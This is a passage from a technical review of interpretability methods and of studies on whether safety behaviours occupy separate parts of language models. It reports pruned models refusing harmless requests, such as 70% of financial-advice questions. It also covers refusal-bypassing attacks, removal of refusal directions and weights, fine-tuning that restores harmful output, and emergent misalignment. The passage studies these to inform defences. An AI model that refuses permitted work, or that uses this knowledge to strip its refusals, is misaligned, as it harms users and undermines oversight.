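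Méloux and colleagues use a lenient standard for a perfect circuit, requiring only that it give correct answers on its own. A completeness test would probably reject many of their 85 perfect circuits, because other sufficient circuits remain in the network as backups. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out. They also consider the view that several explanations are acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network. An additivity test is less exposed to the problem of multiple explanations, because the cross-split share has only one true value once a researcher has named the two groups of parts, the output and the distribution of replacement values.

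### Mapping an algorithm onto a network

In a circuit search, researchers find components first and interpret them afterwards, whereas in causal abstraction they start with an algorithm and test whether the network implements it. One algorithm used in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) takes four inputs, checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and then compares the two results.

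To test for this algorithm, a researcher learns an invertible map from a layer's activations to new coordinates and assigns some of the coordinates to each of the algorithm's intermediate results. The researcher then runs the network on one input, replaces the coordinates for one result with their values from another input, maps back to activations and lets the network finish. The trial succeeds if the network's answer matches the algorithm's answer after the same swap. The proportion of successful trials is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

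High accuracy sounds like good evidence that the network computes the two results separately. Sutter and colleagues proved, however, that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs never produce identical activations in a layer, and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output. (The others are that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.)

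The map can act as a lookup table because the activations still identify the input. For every combination of swapped values, it can look up activations that happen to produce the answer the algorithm requires. The separation is then in the map rather than in the network.

In experiments, flexible maps could align an algorithm even with untrained networks. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models of several sizes on the task of choosing who receives something. A nonlinear map reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights. It also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which cannot perform the task, though less accurately than with their random versions. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only when the 410-million-parameter model had finished training.

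The type of map also affected the conclusion about where a computation takes place. In a small network trained on the task with two equalities, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which would suggest that the results are no longer separate there. But nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in all three layers.

Restricting the search to linear maps reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows, both theoretically and experimentally, that linear maps can also find a direction that imitates the hypothesised variable by linking features with no causal connection. In one case, a more flexible kind of linear map found a spurious pathway through which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Subspace methods such as Saha and colleagues' therefore need two controls, a search on a random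 network and a search on tasks that share a computation.

### How a sparse autoencoder describes activations

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a sum of features. If x is the list of activations in a layer, the autoencoder computes

h = max(0, W_E x + b_E) and x̂ = W_D h + b_D.

Each entry of h is the strength of one feature, and the corresponding column of W_D is that feature's direction. Training adjusts the weights and the constants b_E and b_D to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ hᵢ, the form given in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most features at zero on any given input. There are usually many more features than neurons.

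The output x̂ is a sum with one term per feature, but this sum describes only the activations, and the features can still interact in later layers. For example, if a later layer squares the total, features with strengths of 3 and 4 have a four-point difference of 49 − 9 − 16 + 0 = 24. The difference would be 0 if their effects were additive. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), feature analysis describes activations in isolation, whereas many behaviours arise from interactions among components across layers.

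The sum is also incomplete. When researchers replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as it had after 10% of its training, according to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The missing part, x − x̂, evidently matters, and two groups of features could interact through it without the interaction appearing in the feature list.

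The number of features does not indicate the number of modules, because larger autoencoders tend to split a feature into several narrower ones. Depending on the autoencoder size the researcher chose, there might be one feature for deference or separate features for deference to doctors, teachers and parents.

### Testing whether a feature can be divided

Some quantities take more than one direction to represent. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. The team grouped an autoencoder's features by the similarity of their directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. Interventions on the larger models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B provided evidence that they use such circles to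 answer questions like which day comes four days after Monday.

The separability index distinguishes a true two-dimensional feature from two features side by side. It is the smallest mutual information between the feature's coordinates a and b over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, so the index is zero if some rotation makes a and b statistically independent.

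Two unrelated yes-or-no facts can place the activations at the four corners of a square with equal probability. If the axes run along the square's diagonals, one coordinate gives an average of 1 bit of information about the other. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees aligns them with the sides and reduces the mutual information to zero, so the feature is separable. The seven days of the week, spaced evenly around a circle, are not separable under any rotation. Their mutual information is lowest when three pairs of days share a value on one axis, and it is still 1.95 bits.

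Engels and colleagues also count a feature as divisible if it is a mixture of two features that are never active together, such as one for dog breeds and one for car brands. They measure this by finding the direction along which the largest share of points lies close to zero. A feature that fails both tests for divisibility is irreducible.

These tests help a researcher avoid drawing a boundary through a single quantity, as would happen if the circle's two coordinates were assigned to different modules. But they measure how often values occur together in text, not what the network does with them. A later neuron may respond only when both yes-or-no facts are true, even though the facts are perfectly independent. Conversely, two coordinates that are closely related in text may have additive effects on the output.

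A later LessWrong post, *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold* (2026), also reports finding the circle for days of the week in Gemma-2-2B, and says the shape is cleaner in learned features than in raw activations. The number of features in such a shape depends partly on how one describes it. For example, an article in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's publication for interpretability research, describes a model's representation of position in a text both as a family of separate features and as a single curve.

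### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Researchers often judge features by whether people or language models can describe them. A language model reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. A model then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the feature's interpretability score.

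Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether automated interpretability scores depend on anything a model has learned. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, then scored 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder.

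In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control, a trained model received random input vectors, with a different vector each time the same word appeared. Its features scored close to chance, which shows that the scoring method detects some kind of structure. But that structure can come from the text, as it did for the probes of BERT's random copies.

The trained and random models did have different kinds of features. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract ideas, whereas features in the random models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth.

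Trained and random networks do not always score so similarly. The random versions of the smaller Pythia models scored relatively low, and earlier researchers had found clear differences between trained and random versions of one-layer transformers and of transformers that play chess. The results also do not show that the features in trained models are meaningless. Heap and colleagues recommend random networks as a routine comparison, along with measures of how abstract the features are. For claims of modularity, this means that a clear description of a feature, such as "the user is insistent", does not show that the model learned a separate mechanism for deference, since the feature could be little more than a detector for the word "definitely".

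### Dividing the weights into components

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, divide a network's weights instead of its activations. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ.

Each piece reads the activations along one direction, v, and writes its result along another, u. A matrix can have more pieces than neurons, and a piece can use many neurons.

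Many sets of pieces add up to W, so the method looks for one where the network needs as few pieces as possible on each input.

1. For each input x, a small trained network predicts the importance gᵢ of every piece, from 0 to 1.
2. The method multiplies each piece by a random number between gᵢ and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays intact, and one with an importance of 0 may shrink by any amount.
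3. It runs the network with these altered weights and compares the output with the original.
4. Training adjusts the pieces and the predicted importances so that the outputs match, the pieces add up to W, and the importances are as low as possible.

Step 2 is a much stronger test than removing all the unimportant pieces together. Suppose one piece adds 1 to the output and another subtracts 1. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the method has to count both as important.

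Bushnaq and colleagues tried the method on small networks whose structure was largely known. One network compresses five inputs, few of which are active at once, into two neurons and then reconstructs them. Each input uses its own column of the weight matrix, and the method found five components that matched these columns almost exactly in direction and length. They also tested a version with an added layer that copies its input, and the method correctly identified that layer as a single component instead of splitting it by input.

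A harder example has 50 neurons and computes x + max(0, x) for each of 100 inputs. The functions have to share neurons, because there are twice as many functions as neurons. The method still found 100 pieces in the first matrix, one for each function. Functions can therefore have separate weights even when they share all their neurons, much as Csordás and colleagues argued.

The method's success on the second matrix is less convincing. It found 50 pieces that always acted together as one component, whereas an earlier method had found about 100 separate components. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the earlier result to a badly chosen setting, but they did not know beforehand which answer was right. The new method also depends on a setting, since it split this matrix into roughly one piece per input when they penalised importance too heavily.

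Even perfectly recovered pieces can interact. In an idealised version of the network with five inputs, the five columns are unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle. Each output is max(0, s), where s is the sum of the inputs, each weighted by the cosine of the angle between its vector and the output's vector. When only input 1 is active, the first output is 1. When only input 3 is active, the first output is max(0, −0.81) = 0, because its vector is 144 degrees from the first. When both are active, the first output is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The four-point difference is therefore 0.19 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −0.81. The network works well only because two inputs are rarely active at once.

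### Components of a language model's weights

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extends the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Training uses random ablations and also searches for the combination of unimportant pieces whose removal does the most damage. The resulting decomposition has about 10,000 active pieces, of which 205 on average matter for any one token. In the attention layers, a piece typically spans several heads, so ablating whole heads could easily miss the separation between two pieces.

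Testing the removal of pieces in any combination shows how incomplete the decomposition still is. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the predictions differed from the original model's by 0.83, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. The difference was 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. The search could remove only pieces that the method had judged unimportant for the input. The effects of these pieces may interact, or many small effects may add up, and this experiment cannot distinguish the two. The paper argues that complete robustness may be an unreasonable requirement, because a strong enough search can exploit random noise in unused parts of the network.

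In the recurring example, where the user contradicts a fact the model knows, passing this test would not show whether the effects of recall and deference on the answer are additive. The pieces for recall and for deference should both be important on such a question, so the method leaves both in place.

The paper makes a first attempt to measure interactions between important pieces. Its score for a pair multiplies how much the two pieces write to the same neurons by how often they are strongly active together. Most scores were small. The large ones were mainly between pieces of the same component or involved a few pieces that interacted with nearly everything. The paper calls the measure crude because it does not show whether an interaction affects the output.

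The few highly connected pieces matter for modularity because a single piece linked to all the others puts the whole layer into one connected component of the interaction graph, however cleanly the rest divides. A researcher could hold such pieces fixed and test whether the others then separate, as in Bogdanov and Wang's test with a third set of variables. The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect some separation. A model that uses the same layer to recall where the Eiffel Tower is and to count months would make mistakes if the two computations interfered.

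*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) develops the idea that each piece reads one feature and writes another. It expresses a matrix's output at one token as the sum of gᵢ(vᵢ·x)uᵢ over all pieces. Each gᵢ depends on the activations for the whole text, so changing what one piece reads can switch another piece on or off, even though the formula is a sum.

### Three verdicts on one small network

Suppose a network answers questions on which a user may have given a wrong opinion. Part A outputs k, which is 1 if the model knows the answer and 0 otherwise. Part B outputs o, which is 1 if the user has given an opinion and 0 otherwise. Three neurons read these values:

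n₁ = max(0, k), n₂ = max(0, o), n₃ = max(0, k + o − 1).

The log-odds of the right answer against the user's wrong one are 4n₁ − 2n₂ − 3n₃.

| Knows the answer | User gives an opinion | n₁, n₂, n₃ | Log-odds | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Yes | No | 1, 0, 0 | 4 | 98% |
| No | Yes | 0, 1, 0 | −2 | 12% |
| Yes | Yes | 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 27% |

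A researcher looking for circuits finds two separate mechanisms. To study recall, they use questions without an opinion and find a circuit made of A and n₁. To study deference without recall interfering, they use questions the model cannot answer and find a circuit made of B and n₂. On its own prompts, each circuit is faithful, complete and minimal, and the two circuits share no components. Neither includes n₃, which is active only when the model can recall the answer and the user contradicts it.

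A sparse autoencoder trained on the three neurons learns three features. If feature directions have length 1, the total strength of the features is at least the length of the activation they add up to, so the total is smallest when every distinct activation direction has its own feature. One feature is active for a known answer without an opinion, one for an opinion on an unknown answer, and one for a known answer that the user contradicts. No two are active together, and each has a clear description.

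The four-point test treats A and B as a single module. The difference is −1 − (−2) − 4 + 0 = −3. If the four cases are equally common, the cross-split share is 11%. The two circuits would suggest log-odds of 4 − 2 = 2 when the user contradicts a known answer, and so a right answer 88% of the time instead of 27%. (The same test on n₁ and n₂ would give zero, because the output is a weighted sum of the neurons. The interaction arises earlier, where n₃ combines k and o.)

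The verdicts also lead to different repairs when the model recalls the right answer but defers. Deleting n₂, the neuron in the deference circuit, raises the log-odds from −1 to 1, so the model is right 73% of the time. Deleting the third feature raises them only to 0, or 50%, because that feature also carries the recalled fact. Setting B's output to zero raises them to 4, or 98%, because it silences both n₂ and n₃ but not n₁.

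## What has been shown about safety-relevant behaviours

To test whether a safety-relevant behaviour has its own part of a language model, most published studies measure selectivity by removing something and checking what else changes. Others compare directions or features, and only a few allow an estimate of interactions. One team reports a distinct mechanism for harmful output, while another finds no subspace that serves safety without also serving general learning. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the two teams studied different parts and functions and used different tests of separation.

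### Harmful output

Orgad and colleagues claim selective modularity at the level of individual weights. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. They used gradients to estimate how much setting each weight to zero would hinder the model in producing a set of harmful responses. They then set the highest-scoring weights to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 of Llama's 8 billion.

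They then gave the models harmful requests from a different dataset, using several attacks meant to get past refusal. A classifier scored each response from 0 to 1, giving high scores only to responses that were both compliant and specific. In one attack that used requests in ten languages, deleting the weights lowered the average score from 0.24 to 0.001 in Llama and by more than 99% in both Qwen models.

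These scores are low partly because the pruned models refuse more often. In the hardest test, which also took away the model's ability to refuse, Llama's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35. On the requests that the researchers had used to choose their settings, the score fell by 82%, while accuracy on trivia questions dropped by at most five percentage points. The two tests may have used different pruning settings, but the gap is a reason to trust the separate dataset more.

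The table shows what else changed in two of the models. In the first four rows, the researchers prevented the models from refusing, because the pruned models otherwise refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful.

| Ability | Llama, intact | Llama, pruned | Qwen 14B, intact | Qwen 14B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests judged harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
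| Harmless requests judged harmless | 98% | 68% | 100% | 88% |
| Quality of explanations of harm (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |

Orgad and colleagues conclude that producing harmful content is separate from understanding it. The models kept most of their ability to recognise and explain harm, but the pruned Llama classified 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%. It also refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%. Qwen 14B still answered nearly all of these questions but apologised in 73% of its responses. General benchmarks would not have revealed this damage, because it affects harmless requests that resemble those the models have learned to refuse.

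Several controls support the claim that these particular weights matter. Deleting the same number of random weights, matched for size and location, changed almost nothing. Deleting the next-highest-scoring weights reduced harmful output less, and in Llama it did more damage to instruction following. Using the same method to target factual recall reduced harmful output roughly in proportion to trivia accuracy, so the method does not separate every ability it targets from others.

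The weights also contribute to more than one kind of harmful output. The researchers identified weights using requests for one type of harmful content, such as malware, pruned them, and tested the model on another type, such as hate speech, excluding requests that belonged to both. Harmful output fell substantially in almost every combination. The weights that mattered for different harms overlapped considerably with each other, but hardly at all with those that mattered for trivia.

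These weights are spread across many layers. In Llama, deleting only those in a particular half of the layers had the full effect, but deleting those in any one quarter did not. In the Qwen models, even deleting those in half the layers was not enough. The weights also cannot produce harmful text by themselves, since a model that keeps only these weights stops working altogether. Producing harmful text requires these weights but also uses much of the rest of the network.

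### The effect of alignment training

The separation appears mainly in models that have had alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful and refuse harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues measured how much they could reduce harmful output while losing at most five percentage points of trivia accuracy. The reduction was 48% in the original Llama model and 92% in the aligned version.

The researchers also followed one model, OLMo-3-7B, through its training. The reduction from deleting the weights was 37% after the first stage of pretraining, 82% after fine-tuning on example answers, and 98% after preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers. When they also removed the model's ability to refuse, the reduction was only 38% after fine-tuning, compared with 83% after preference training. Deleting the weights after fine-tuning had therefore mostly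 made the model refuse more, and it substantially impaired the model's ability to produce harmful text only after preference training.

This is good evidence that the separation develops late in training, but it does not show that preference training is the cause, because each version of OLMo had also received more training than the one before. A controlled comparison would train copies of the same model for equally long, with and without the safety data. The separation also varied with model size. The smallest Qwen model tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, showed none, and the 14-billion and 32-billion versions showed the most.

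### Refusal and harmful output

Orgad and colleagues also report a double dissociation between refusal and harmful output. Deleting the harmful-output weights left the models able to refuse, while deleting a different set of weights impaired refusal but left the models able to produce harmful text. The two sets hardly overlapped.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of how the two deletions interact. In Qwen 14B, under one attack, the harmfulness score was 0.17 with both sets of weights in place, 0.64 without the refusal weights, 0.01 without the harmful-output weights and 0.03 without either set. The four-point difference is 0.17 − 0.64 − 0.01 + 0.03 = −0.45, which is large for a score that runs from 0 to 1. Deleting the refusal weights raises the score by 0.47 when the model can produce harmful text, but by only 0.02 when it mostly can't.

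A product would behave this way. If the score is the probability of not refusing times the harmfulness of what the model then writes, removing refusal should multiply the score by the same factor in both cases. It multiplies the score by 3.8 in the first case and by between 3 and 5 in the second, where rounding has a large effect. The researchers chose the pruning settings for the two conditions separately, so these may differ slightly. The two functions can therefore be separate in the sense of a double dissociation and still be strongly non-additive when measured by the probability of harm, which is what matters to a user, rather than by its logarithm.

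A third function, recognising harm, seems less separate from refusal. Orgad and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues' *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) as evidence that a model represents the harmfulness of a request and its own refusal in different directions. A model could then represent a request as harmful without refusing it. However, when Orgad and colleagues deleted refusal weights from Qwen 14B, the share of harmful requests that it judged harmful fell from 99% to 63%. The two findings are compatible, because even when two things are represented in different directions, a change to one can affect the other.

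### Why perpendicular directions may not be independent

Refusal can depend on a low-dimensional signal in a model's activations. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, show that this signal can involve more than one direction. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions where every direction between them also influenced refusal. As the number of directions grew, the weakest combinations had much less effect, especially in smaller models.

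Removing an activation's component along one direction leaves its component along a perpendicular direction unchanged in that layer, but can change it in later layers, so perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent. Suppose an activation has a component of 2 along one direction and 1 along a perpendicular one, and the next layer adds half the first component to the second. The second component then becomes 2. If a researcher removes the first component beforehand, the second stays at 1 in the next layer.

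Wollschläger and colleagues observed such effects in real models. They found a second refusal direction perpendicular to one that earlier researchers had used. Removing either direction reduced how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

They therefore propose a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged in every layer. This similarity is the activation's component along the direction divided by the activation's total length. In Gemma 2 2B, they found a direction that was nearly representationally independent of the original one. They then found several more that each influenced refusal more than random directions did, although those found later had weaker effects.

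This standard accounts for everything that happens between layers, which a comparison of angles cannot do. But it concerns how strongly the directions appear in the activations, not how they affect the output, so the two units of the first toy network would meet it even though their effects on the output interact.

Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing more of these directions from Gemma 2 2B affected refusal progressively more, with diminishing returns, and they interpret this as evidence of several distinct mechanisms. Henson's objection to additive-effects arguments also applies here, because a single mechanism that sums several inputs would weaken step by step as it lost them. The diminishing returns do not distinguish between these explanations either, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

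Their results also show how much a claim of selectivity can depend on which direction is removed. Removing the original direction from Gemma 2 2B lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, from 55.8 to 47.8. Removing a direction chosen partly to avoid side effects lowered it only to 51.4. Some of the apparent overlap between refusal and truthfulness therefore came from the first choice of direction.

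### Safety and general learning

If safety had its own subspace of the weights, a developer could protect it while customers fine-tuned the rest of the model. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted the weights of the original model from those of its aligned version, and used the directions in which alignment training had changed the weights most as the candidate safety subspace. They repeated the tests with models they had fine-tuned only on safe responses, so that the change in weights would reflect safety more directly.

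Next they fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful responses. In the first test they kept only the part of each new weight change that lay inside the candidate subspace. The subspace contained a similar share of both changes, whereas a subspace specific to safety should contain much of the change from harmful responses and little of the change from mathematics. Keeping the part inside the candidate subspace also made both kinds of training more effective than keeping the part inside a random subspace of the same size.

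The candidate subspace's advantage over random subspaces could be small. Full fine-tuning on harmful responses raised the harmfulness score of Llama 3.2 1B from 2.80 to 4.07 on a 1-to-5 scale. With three quarters of the directions kept, the score was 3.66 for the candidate subspace and about 3.55 for the two random controls.

The second test is closer to how a developer would use such a subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful responses, then removed the part of the weight change that lay in the candidate subspace. Harmfulness fell, but only about as fast as when they removed random directions, and mathematical ability fell faster.

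In a third test, they compared the main directions of the different weight changes. Their measure of overlap is 0 when every direction in one subspace is perpendicular to every direction in the other, and 1 when one subspace contains the other. Two random subspaces have an average overlap of k/d, where k is the dimension of the larger subspace and d is the dimension of the whole space. For example, two perpendicular planes in three-dimensional space share one line, so their overlap is 1/2, less than the 2/3 expected by chance.

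All the weight changes overlapped more than random subspaces would. The overlap was greatest between harmful fine-tuning and training on mathematics. If the changes shared a safety subspace, one might expect the greatest overlap between alignment training and harmful fine-tuning, because they push safety in opposite directions. Activations showed no clear separation either, since those for two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics problems.

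These tests are evidence against a subspace that contains most of what fine-tuning changes about safety and little else. They do not rule out a small selective part, because the overlap measure gives the most weight to directions with large changes or large activations. Suppose the activations for harmful and harmless prompts both vary along the same 20 directions, with a standard deviation of 10. The activations for harmful prompts also have a component of 1 along a 21st direction, where those for harmless prompts have 0. The first 20 directions contain more than 99.9% of the total squared activation in both groups, so the measured overlap at a 99% cutoff is exactly 1. But a probe that uses only the 21st direction distinguishes the two groups perfectly.

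### Safety and language

A part of a network can be separate from general ability and still depend on something else. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) studied whether safety-related features are separate from features that identify the prompt's language. They applied sparse autoencoders to every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT, using questions in eight languages.

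For each language and layer, they selected the five features whose activity was most informative about whether the model would respond harmfully, the five most informative about whether it would respond safely, and the five most informative about the language. They then measured the overlap between sets in two ways. The first was the number of features two sets shared, divided by the number of distinct features across both, so two sets of five with one feature in common score 1/9. For the second, they found the most similar direction in one set to each feature's direction in the other, and averaged these similarities.

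In the Llama and Qwen models, the directions for safety and language were most similar in the late layers, where the safety features were also most informative. In Gemma, the safety and language features stayed largely separate throughout. Upadhyaya and Sikdar attribute this contrast to differences between the models. But they trained the autoencoders for Llama and Qwen themselves and used publicly released ones for Gemma, so the autoencoders may explain part of it. Training both kinds of autoencoder on the same model would help show whether they do.

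The second measure also needs a baseline, because the best of several matches is above zero on average even for random directions. In 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama's activations, the best of five random matches has an average cosine similarity of about 0.018. Upadhyaya and Sikdar give 0.021 as an example of low similarity, between English and Hindi safety features, which is about what chance would produce.

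Besides comparing directions, they suppressed or amplified the safety features while the models wrote their responses, and measured the rate of harmful responses, the proportion of lines in the expected language, and fluency. They report that the similarity between safety and language features predicted changes in all three. In one case with high similarity between languages, the response switched entirely to another language. This is direct evidence against selectivity, since a change intended to affect safety also affected the language.

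Orgad and colleagues used English prompts to find harmful-output weights, yet deleting those weights reduced harmful output in all ten languages they tested. This is consistent with the entanglement, because a shared mechanism for harmful output could receive different signals from different languages. The reduction is also little evidence of whether the pruned models still replied in the right language.

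### How the positive and negative results fit together

| Study | Parts | Functions compared | Test of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues | Individual weights | Producing harmful text and other abilities | Damage after deletion |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | Directions in activations | Different influences on refusal | Effect of removing one direction on the strength of another |
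| Ponkshe and colleagues | Subspaces of weight changes and activations | Safety and mathematics | Overlap, and the effects of keeping or removing a subspace |
| Upadhyaya and Sikdar | Sparse features | Safety and language | Similarity of directions, and side effects of changing features |

Most of the disagreement between Orgad and colleagues and Ponkshe and colleagues comes from differences in what they tested. A set of 40,000 weights scattered through a network can be crucial to one behaviour without forming a subspace that contains the main effects of training. Orgad and colleagues also excluded weights that mattered for ordinary instructions, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues used the largest changes from alignment training, regardless of what those changes did.

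The two studies also concern different periods, since deleting weights shows what the model depends on now, while comparing weight changes concerns how it learns. Orgad and colleagues found that fine-tuning a pruned model on 30 harmful examples largely restored its harmful output, although some of the new responses only looked like harmful answers and contained no usable information. The model evidently still had most of the relevant knowledge, and other weights could take over expressing it. Harmful output can therefore depend on weights specific to it at present, even though no subspace keeps safety separate from further learning.

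The evidence a developer needs depends on the intervention. Evidence like Orgad and colleagues' is needed for deleting weights from a model that nobody will train again. If customers will fine-tune the model, keeping it safe requires the kind of separation that Ponkshe and colleagues looked for and did not find.

### Removing several capabilities together

Joint removals give more direct evidence about interactions. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) wanted one model to give different users access to different capabilities. They rewrote 84 weight matrices of Qwen3-1.7B so that the components of each had a fixed order, then used "gates" that switch off every component after a chosen point. For each of three hazardous subjects (biology, chemistry and cybersecurity), they searched for gates that lowered the model's accuracy on that subject but preserved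 its other knowledge.

If a user should have access to neither biology nor chemistry, the model applies both sets of gates. Vanagas and colleagues tested 54 pairs and 24 triples of such sets. They used one half of every benchmark for the search and the other half only for the final measurements.

In 102 of 180 comparisons on the search half, the combined gates appeared to suppress a subject less than one of the sets did alone. On the reserved half, this happened in only 35. No combination on the reserved half restored more than 2.4 percentage points of accuracy on a subject that one of its sets had suppressed, and none of these increases was statistically significant. The apparent interaction came mostly from selecting gates that happened to perform well on the search questions.

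The effect of a single set of gates also shrank on the reserved questions. Suppression fell by half or more for every subject, and it disappeared for cybersecurity. A researcher who had reported only the results from the search half would have claimed a selective part for cybersecurity and a strong interaction, neither of which held up on the reserved questions.

Useful knowledge was more vulnerable to combined removals. Vanagas and colleagues measured the margin by which the model preferred the right answer on questions in neighbouring subjects, such as college biology. They describe the margins as combining roughly linearly, with a slope of 0.66 on the reserved questions, where exact additivity would give 1. The model answered 92 questions correctly under either the biology gates or the chemistry gates alone, and it got 3 of these wrong under both (3%, with a 95% confidence interval from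 about 1% to 9%).

These losses can occur even if the effects on the margin add exactly, because an answer may survive either removal but not both. Vanagas and colleagues prove that the separate losses of accuracy put no limit on the combined loss. Removing two sets together can lose every retained answer even if removing either one alone loses none. A developer who plans to remove several capabilities therefore has to test removing them together, even if each removal looks harmless.

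### Building the modules in

Developers can also train a model so that its capabilities end up in separate parts. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) did this for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised codebase. Its method, GRAM, gives every layer a small block of neurons for each subject, alongside a large core block that is always active.

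During training, the label on each batch of text determines which blocks are active and which weights change:

1. Text about virology passes through the core block and the virology block.
2. Training always updates the virology block on this text but updates the shared weights only half the time.
3. Ordinary text updates the shared weights. In a fifth of these batches, one randomly chosen extra block is also active, so that the core learns to work with or without it.
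4. After training, a developer switches off the blocks for any subjects that a user should not have access to.

Roland and colleagues measure how much of a capability remains by comparing the model with a standard one trained on all the data. If a model with a block switched off predicts virology papers as well as the standard model did after 60% of its training, its compute ratio for virology is 0.6. This ratio should be compared with that of a model trained without virology papers, because even that model can use its general knowledge of English and science to predict them. Its ratio is therefore above 0, which would mean no ability.

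In a small experiment with children's stories, GRAM came very close to this standard. With one topic's block switched off, the compute ratio for that topic was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without it. For topics whose blocks were switched on, the ratio averaged 0.95, compared with 0.96 for separately trained models.

For the technical subjects, Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. At every size, GRAM's results were close to those of models trained on filtered data. Larger models fell further behind standard models of the same size in the forgotten subjects. The two largest sizes had only one training run each, and at 5 billion parameters GRAM's performance in virology, the subject it was meant to retain, departed from the trend. Roland and colleagues attribute this departure to their training settings.

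They also fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from the missing subject to test whether the forgotten knowledge was easy to restore. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as data filtering did. A conventional unlearning method had appeared to work well, but the fine-tuning reversed most of its effect.

GRAM's advantage over filtering was clearest when half the training text had no label. Filtering treats unlabelled text as ordinary, so the model learns the sensitive subjects from it. With GRAM, every block is active on unlabelled text, and the blocks that already specialise in a subject seem to absorb most of what the model learns about it. The average compute ratio for forgotten subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering.

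The model was as good at virology with all four extra blocks switched on as with the virology block alone. When Roland and colleagues trained a separate low-rank adapter (a small addition to the weights) for each subject, using several adapters at once generally reduced performance. These comparisons supply two of the four runs needed to measure interactions with a four-point difference. The other two runs, with the virology block off, would show whether the remaining blocks can partly replace it.

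Roland and colleagues used modular pretraining to keep knowledge of a subject out of most of the network, so little was left to restore. Orgad and colleagues pruned an ordinary model, which disrupted its production of harmful text but left most of the knowledge in place. The separation they found appeared mainly after alignment training. Roland and colleagues created theirs during pretraining and do not know whether alignment training would strengthen or weaken it.

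GRAM requires text that can be labelled by capability, and it cannot cleanly separate capabilities that overlap heavily. Labelling is fairly easy for virology but would be much harder for sycophancy, because polite agreement in a training document is sycophantic only if the speaker had reason to disagree.

### Misalignment and sycophancy

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as dangerous medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues tested whether this general bad behaviour depends on different weights from the narrow bad answers. They fine-tuned a model on bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance and used its answers to find the responsible weights. They then deleted those weights from the original model and fine-tuned it again.

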